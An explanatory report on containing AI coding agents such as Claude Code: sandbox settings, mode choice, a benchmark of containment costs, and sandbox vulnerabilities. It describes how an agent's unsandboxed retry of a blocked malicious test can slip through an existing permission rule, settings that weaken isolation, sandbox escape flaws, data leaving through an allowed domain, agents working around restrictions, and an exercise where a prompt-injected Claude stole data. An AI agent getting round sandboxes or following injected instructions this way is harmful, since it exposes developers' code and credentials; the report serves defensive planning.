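*Unsandboxed retries* of blocked commands are less visible. The setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` permits them by default, and the permission mode normally decides who approves each one:

| Claude Code's permission mode | What happens to the retry |
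|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | The user gets a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed |
| Auto | A classifier evaluates the command |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code denies it |
| `bypassPermissions` | It runs without a prompt |

An existing permission rule can skip that approval. Suppose the developer has told Claude Code to allow `pytest *` so that it stops asking about tests. A malicious test tries to contact an external server, and the sandbox blocks it. Claude sees a failed test and retries `pytest` outside the sandbox. The same rule approves the second run, so the test now runs with the developer's permissions and without a prompt. The developer probably didn't realize that the rule would also allow runs outside the sandbox.

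Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` closes this route. It doesn't help if the sandbox never starts, so Anthropic's example for companies combines three settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

*Open Unix sockets* let a sandboxed command send requests to programs outside the sandbox, such as Docker's background service. On Linux, Claude Code can only open all of them or none. The Linux filter that blocks them is optional, and without it they are all open. On WSL2, opening them lets sandboxed commands start Windows programs that run outside the sandbox.

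Three other settings also weaken the sandbox. `allowAppleEvents` lets sandboxed commands on macOS start other applications outside the sandbox. `filesystem.disabled` removes all limits on files and leaves only the network limits. `allowNestedUserNamespaces` helps some browsers run on Linux, but Anthropic warns users who turn it on not to rely on any of the sandbox's restrictions to stop a malicious command. Claude Code does not let a repository turn on any of these settings.

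A host should record the exceptions next to the mode. If an exception lets code that the agent wrote run with the account's full permissions, the host should treat the episode as enabled and require the same authority to start it as for any other enabled episode.

### Should external agents be disabled by default?

The case for disabling external agents by default is that somebody should first decide whether sending them code is acceptable. A host may add agent support in a routine update, and many of its users never asked for it. If the feature is on, a single comment or click could send their source code to a company with which they have no agreement. A sandbox does not prevent this, because the agent has to send code to its model.

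If external agents are disabled by default, the host can also ask the other questions when one is enabled, such as which account to bill and which repositories the agent may read.

The argument against strict settings is that they delay work. Anthropic argues that constant interruptions slow developers down, and a feature that needs an administrator's approval can hold them up for days. Some will not wait, and they can install Claude Code in a few minutes and run it in an ordinary terminal, where the host's sandbox, proxy and logs do not apply. Strict settings in the host could then leave the company less protected than moderate ones. It is hard to know how many developers work around the host this way, partly because the host has no record of those sessions.

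Codex suggests a compromise, because it gives users a sandbox by default. That default suits a tool that people install on purpose, because they have already decided to use an agent. It would also suit a host whose customers have all agreed to send code to the model provider, since a sandbox failure leads to a refusal rather than an unprotected run.

For other hosts, disabled is the better default, provided that a user or administrator can easily switch to sandboxed mode. The switch should take one step and come with a plain explanation of what the agent will send and to whom. Switching to enabled mode should take more effort and, in a company, require an administrator's permission. This keeps sandboxed mode easier to use than an unprotected terminal, which is probably the best way to stop people from bypassing the sandbox.

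### Choosing a mode

The mode should depend on how sensitive the data is, how much the host trusts what the agent reads, whether a person is watching, and what isolation the machine can provide.

| Data the agent can reach | What the agent reads | Person watching? | Isolation available | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public code, no secrets | The team's own files | Yes | None | Enabled, with approval prompts on |
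| Public code, no secrets | Public comments or unfamiliar packages | Yes | Process sandbox | Sandboxed |
| Private code | The team's own files | Yes | Process sandbox | Sandboxed |
| Private code | Anything | Yes | None | Disabled, unless an administrator accepts the risk |
| Private code | Anything | No | Container or VM with a network allowlist | Sandboxed |
| Private code | Anything | No | None | Disabled |
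| Passwords or keys for live systems | Anything | Either | Any | Disabled until the host moves them out of reach |
| Code that no outside company may receive | Anything | Either | Any | Disabled, unless the model runs on the host's own machines |

Fewer projects consist only of the team's own files than it seems. A repository that only employees can edit may still depend on packages from PyPI, and the code in those packages runs whenever the tests run. If in doubt, the host should assume that the agent reads untrusted text.

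A person counts as watching only if they will see a prompt and have time to judge it. For unattended episodes, Claude Code has a `denyInsteadOfPrompting` setting, which denies any action that would otherwise wait for approval, so the episode can continue instead of hanging. With this setting on, Claude Code also stops calling the host's approval function, so a host that approves actions in code has to use a hook.

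The host can rely on isolation provided by another system. For example, a CI platform may already run each job in a fresh VM with restricted network access. If the host's preflight check passes there, the host can treat the episode as sandboxed. The check should fail if the VM holds deployment keys or has an open network.

A hospital's developers might want Claude Code to fix failing tests overnight in their patient records system. Some of the test files could contain records copied from real patients, and a US law, HIPAA, restricts who may receive identifiable health information.

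A hospital should start with external agents disabled if the files they would work on contain real patient records, however good the sandbox is. Claude Code would read those files and send their contents to the model provider, and the network allowlist would permit it. Before enabling the agents, the hospital has to either replace the records with invented ones or agree with its lawyers and the provider that the provider may receive them.

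Once it has done so, sandboxed mode is reasonable. Because nobody is watching overnight, the agent should run in a VM that contains the repository and the invented records but has no route to the live database. Anthropic recommends a VM where a security policy requires a separate kernel or no lighter option meets the compliance rules. It also publishes example managed settings for organisations that use its HIPAA configuration, with a sandbox, a network allowlist, credential protection and rules for keeping local data. These settings are a useful starting point, but they do not make the hospital compliant by themselves, and they apply inside the VM only if the hospital installs them there.

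The hospital's administrators should set the agent's execution mode, and neither the developers nor settings in the repository should be able to loosen it. If the VM fails to start one night, the tests stay broken until morning.

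## What does containment cost, and how well has it held?

A host that refuses to run agents without a sandbox loses some work whenever the sandbox fails. Even when the sandbox works, an agent may take longer or fail because it can't install a system package or reach a website. Davidovich and colleagues measured these effects on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

### The same tasks under three policies

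The study paired 12 language models with agent programs. OpenAI's three models ran in Codex, Anthropic's four in Claude Code, and xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, xAI's own agent. The other four models ran in a general-purpose agent called Terminus-2. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

- *Open*: the agent ran as root, the Linux administrator account, with an open network and writable files.
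- *Non-root*: the agent ran as an ordinary user and could not become root. The policy added no network or file limits.
- *Strict*: the agent ran as an ordinary user with further limits on privileges. It could reach only the 205 domains on the allowlist and the agent vendor's server, and could write only to the project, temporary folders and the agent's own folders.

This produced 9,612 attempts, which the benchmark's own tests scored as successes or failures. The last column of the table compares the cost of one pass through all 89 tasks under the strict and open policies.

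| Model and agent | Success, open | Success, non-root | Success, strict | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
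| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |

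Every pair succeeded less often and cost more under the strict policy than under the open one. Losing root access accounted for most of the drop in success. The average fell from about 74% to 61% when agents ran as ordinary users, then to 59% when the other restrictions were added. The separate effects of the network, file and privilege limits on those last two points can't be determined, because the strict policy introduced them together. Four pairs did slightly better under the strict policy than under the non-root one, probably by chance.

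A small drop in success rate did not always come with a small rise in cost. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but the cost of one pass through the tasks rose from $46 to $123. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, but its success rate fell by 18 percentage points. A host choosing between models should therefore test them under the restrictions it plans to use.

In the study, the operating system enforced rules that the agents had not been told. The researchers counted blocked actions but did not grade compliance, so an agent that tried a forbidden server dozens of times and then solved the task another way still got full marks. The results therefore don't show whether an agent would obey a written rule.

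About a third of the strict-policy attempts with complete records ran into at least one restriction. Network limits blocked something in 500 attempts, privilege limits in 283 and file limits in 158. Attempts that hit the network limits averaged 10.5 refusals each, partly because package installers retry automatically. Network limits caused the most refusals, but losing root reduced success the most, so the number of refusals in a proxy log is a poor guide to how much work the agent failed to do.

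### Where the losses came from

Seven tasks were impossible under the strict policy. Six required changes to protected system folders, and one required a file available only from Hugging Face. On the remaining tasks, the policy lowered average success from 72.5% to 65.1%, about half the drop across all tasks.

The benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strict policy for 50 of the remaining 82 tasks. Agents' success rate on these tasks went from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from noise. For the other 32, the reference solution broke and the researchers had to write a new one. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.6 times as high.

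A host can use this pattern to predict trouble by running the project's usual setup and build scripts inside the sandbox before giving an agent any work. If the scripts work, the agent will probably manage too. If they fail, fixing them once is likely to be cheaper than having an agent work around the problem in every episode.

The researchers looked more closely at two tasks, running GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times on each task under each policy, open and strict. Under the strict policy, the success rate for building a compiler stayed at 84%, but the median cost nearly tripled. For training an image classifier, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. The researchers read all 200 strict-policy runs and attributed 97% of the extra cost to the agents' workarounds, such as building tools from source or finding substitute data.

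Agents rarely gave up early. Of the extra failures on the 82 solvable tasks, about 59% were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Even successful runs took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens, so a host that tightens its policy should also review its time and spending limits. Wrong solutions are harder to deal with than timeouts because somebody has to notice them. They made up almost all of Codex's extra failures.

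Some agents did the work but failed because the benchmark's checks didn't find the required software. In one task, nearly every attempt calculated the right statistics, but the agent had installed a necessary package where only its own script would look. The check opened a new session, couldn't find the package, and failed the attempt. In another task, the check was at fault because it looked for a program only in the usual system location. Every strict-policy attempt scored zero, but about 81% passed once the researchers made the check look in the project folder too. The main results use the original checks, so they slightly overstate the loss.

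### What the study can tell a host

Terminal-Bench lets agents run as root in disposable containers. Claude Code normally runs as an ordinary user on a developer's laptop, so the two-point drop from non-root to strict is probably the more relevant comparison there. A CI platform that runs agents as root could see a larger drop.

A host could reduce either loss by installing a project's packages beforehand. Telling the agent which servers are available might also prevent some retries. But the study's allowlist was long, and a host that allows only the model provider could have more failures.

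The figures also apply only to the particular pairs of model and agent tested. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate under the open policy was 72% in Codex but 35% in Grok Build. All the evidence comes from one benchmark, with three attempts per task and one effort setting for the model. Accomplish AI, which employs the researchers, paid for the study. The researchers have released their code, so others can repeat the study.

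The biggest limitation for a host is that the study did not count how many attacks the restrictions stopped.

### Fewer prompts and fewer harmful actions

Sandboxing can also save people time by reducing the number of permission prompts they have to answer. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced these prompts by 84% in its internal usage. The announcement doesn't include the number of developers, the period measured, or the type of work they were doing.

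The reduction in permission prompts follows largely from how the sandbox works. Claude Code stops asking about most commands that run inside it, whether they are useful, pointless or harmful. The reduction doesn't measure safety, since turning off every prompt without adding a sandbox would reduce prompts by 100% without making the agent safer.

Suppose a developer would have seen 100 prompts and now sees 16. At the 93% approval rate that Anthropic found among users, the developer would have rejected about seven of the 100. Those seven might be among the 16, or the commands might now run inside the sandbox without a prompt. The prompt count can't distinguish these cases, and it doesn't measure the harmful commands that the developer would have approved, which are the ones a sandbox most needs to stop.

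Fewer prompts may still help people pay attention to the ones that remain. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking every step. Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions either group catches.

### When the sandbox blocks ordinary work

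Containment can also cause compatibility problems. At GitLab, a WebSocket failure on 3 June 2026 stopped flows completely, and GitLab rated it severity 2. The sandbox's proxy could not handle WebSocket connections to GitLab's own servers, and the default configuration did not let them bypass it. Projects with custom setups kept working.

GitLab reversed the change that caused the problem, and flows were starting again that day as the fix reached its servers. In the meantime, it told users they could add a line to their configuration to install a specific version of GitLab's command-line tool. This was a reasonable workaround because users could leave the sandbox on. But someone has to remember to remove the line later, or the project may miss security fixes in newer versions.

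Blocking the MCP servers only slowed work down. A flow retried each connection about 20 times over 60 seconds and then finished successfully. The sandbox was working as intended, but it would have looked broken to a developer reading the errors in the log.

Both problems give an operator a reason to weaken the sandbox. In June, flows failed only when the sandbox was on, so turning it off would have looked like the quickest fix. Adding the MCP servers' addresses to the allowlist would have stopped the errors, but also given hostile code in the sandbox more places to send data. An overly broad allowlist is easier to miss than a blocked job, which brings complaints within minutes, because it may cause no visible trouble for months.

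GitLab's issue proposes a better solution: skip servers that are not on the allowlist and log one line explaining why. It also specifies that the change must not weaken network isolation. If an exception is necessary, the host should give it an owner and an expiry date so that a temporary fix does not become permanent. GitLab's two records don't show how often customers respond to such problems by loosening their sandboxes.

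Vendors face the same pressure. Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's local MCP servers out of its virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, they could break when the VM was updated, and some needed databases or other programs on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which of these servers to allow. Moving them may be the right choice for an office product, but the VM no longer contains them.

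### Flaws in the sandbox itself

Flaws in the network sandbox that Claude Code uses have twice left its restrictions ineffective. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479*, an advisory dated 4 December 2025, lists version 0.0.16 of Anthropic's sandbox runtime as the fix for the first flaw. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* lists Claude Code 2.1.88, released in March 2026, as the fix for the second. According to the researchers who reported the second flaw, it had existed since October 2025, so users had relied on a faulty boundary for about five months.

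GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in how the sandbox protected one of Claude Code's settings files, and two later advisories describe further gaps in its file protection. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that could have exposed users' API keys, although there was no confirmed widespread exploitation.

| Product | What could fail | Fixed in | Source |
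|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Network limits | 0.0.16 | GitLab |
| Claude Code | Network limits | 2.1.88 | ThaiCERT |
| Claude Code | Protection of a settings file | 2.1.2 | GitLab |
| Claude Code | Limits on file writes | 2.1.64 | GitLab |
| Claude Code | File protection | 2.1.163 | GitLab |
| Docker Sandboxes | Limits on where API keys can be sent | 0.55.0 | PCQuest |

A long list of fixed flaws shows that a sandbox needs security updates like any other software. It doesn't prove that the product is worse than its competitors, because the product may have more users or more researchers examining it.

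Data can also escape when the sandbox is working as designed. Anthropic describes a case, reported by an outside party, in which data left Claude Cowork through a domain that the allowlist correctly permitted. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function reachable through it.

### Versions, a second control and notice

A host should set a minimum version for both the agent and the sandbox. A minimum of Claude Code 2.1.285 stops a repository from turning unsandboxed retries back on and includes all the Claude Code fixes in the table. If the host installs Anthropic's sandbox runtime separately, the runtime needs its own minimum version.

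Automatic updates may not reach the copy of Claude Code bundled with the Agent SDK. According to one of the advisories, users with Claude Code's standard automatic updates had already received the fix, but those who update manually had to install it themselves. A host that ships the SDK should assume it is in the second group and has to deliver the fix to its own users.

Severity scores are an unreliable guide to which updates can wait. CVE-2025-66479 scored only 2.3 out of 10, yet it could leave the network limits unenforced, which is a serious failure for a host that has turned off approval prompts because it relies on those limits. New versions can also introduce flaws. The flaw fixed in Claude Code 2.1.163 affected versions from 2.1.38 onwards, so a host also needs a way to block particular versions. It can try each update on a few machines and repeat the preflight check before installing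 it everywhere.

Even an up-to-date sandbox may have an undiscovered flaw, as the Hugging Face incident showed, so a host needs a second network control that doesn't rely on the same code, such as an outside firewall. Claude Code's command sandbox uses the same runtime that Anthropic offers for sandboxing the whole agent, so if a host puts one inside the other, a single flaw in the runtime's network filter could affect both. A separate firewall would probably still block a connection that the faulty filter let through. The firewall should have its own short allowlist, because it can't stop data from leaving through a service that both controls permit.

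People need to know when a boundary they relied on has failed. According to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, a researcher accused Anthropic of fixing two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox without properly informing users. ThaiCERT reports that Anthropic says it had found and fixed the flaw patched in March before the researchers reported it. The fix also appeared as a public change to the runtime's code.

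Anthropic may well have found the flaw first, but few users read code changes. An update also protects only future sessions, so users need to check whether anything escaped during the previous five months. A useful notice would list the affected versions and dates, what the agent could have reached, and which keys to replace.

To send such a notice, a host has to know which episodes were affected. It should record the agent version, sandbox version and policy for every episode. It should also keep the outer firewall's logs, because traffic that bypassed the sandbox's proxy would not appear in the proxy's log.

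### The missing comparison

The most useful evidence would be a controlled comparison of how often agents cause harm with and without a sandbox. None of the studies, vendor reports or advisories discussed above contains one.

Anthropic does publish figures for defences other than the sandbox, namely the model and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It says the classifier catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they run. On one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

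In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude stole data in 24 of 25 attempts after a researcher tricked an employee into giving it malicious instructions. Anthropic argues that only limits on files and network access would reliably have stopped this. The argument is convincing, but Anthropic does not report repeating the attempts with those limits in place.

Comparing ordinary users who turn on a sandbox with those who don't would be difficult. Sandbox users may be more careful, or they may give their agents riskier work. Sandboxes also log blocked actions, so these users could appear to have more incidents only because more of their incidents are recorded.

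Serious incidents are probably rare. If one episode in 10,000 caused harm and a sandbox halved that rate, a randomised trial would need roughly 470,000 episodes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A trial with planted attacks would need far fewer episodes. Researchers could give agents the same tasks and the same malicious files, randomly assign each attempt to run with or without a sandbox, and count how often a fake password reached a test server. They could also measure task success in the same trial to see whether the sandbox made agents less able to complete their work.

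Without such trials, a host has to rely on its own tests and the vendor's documentation. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account of its products as an exception, which includes several of the failures described here.
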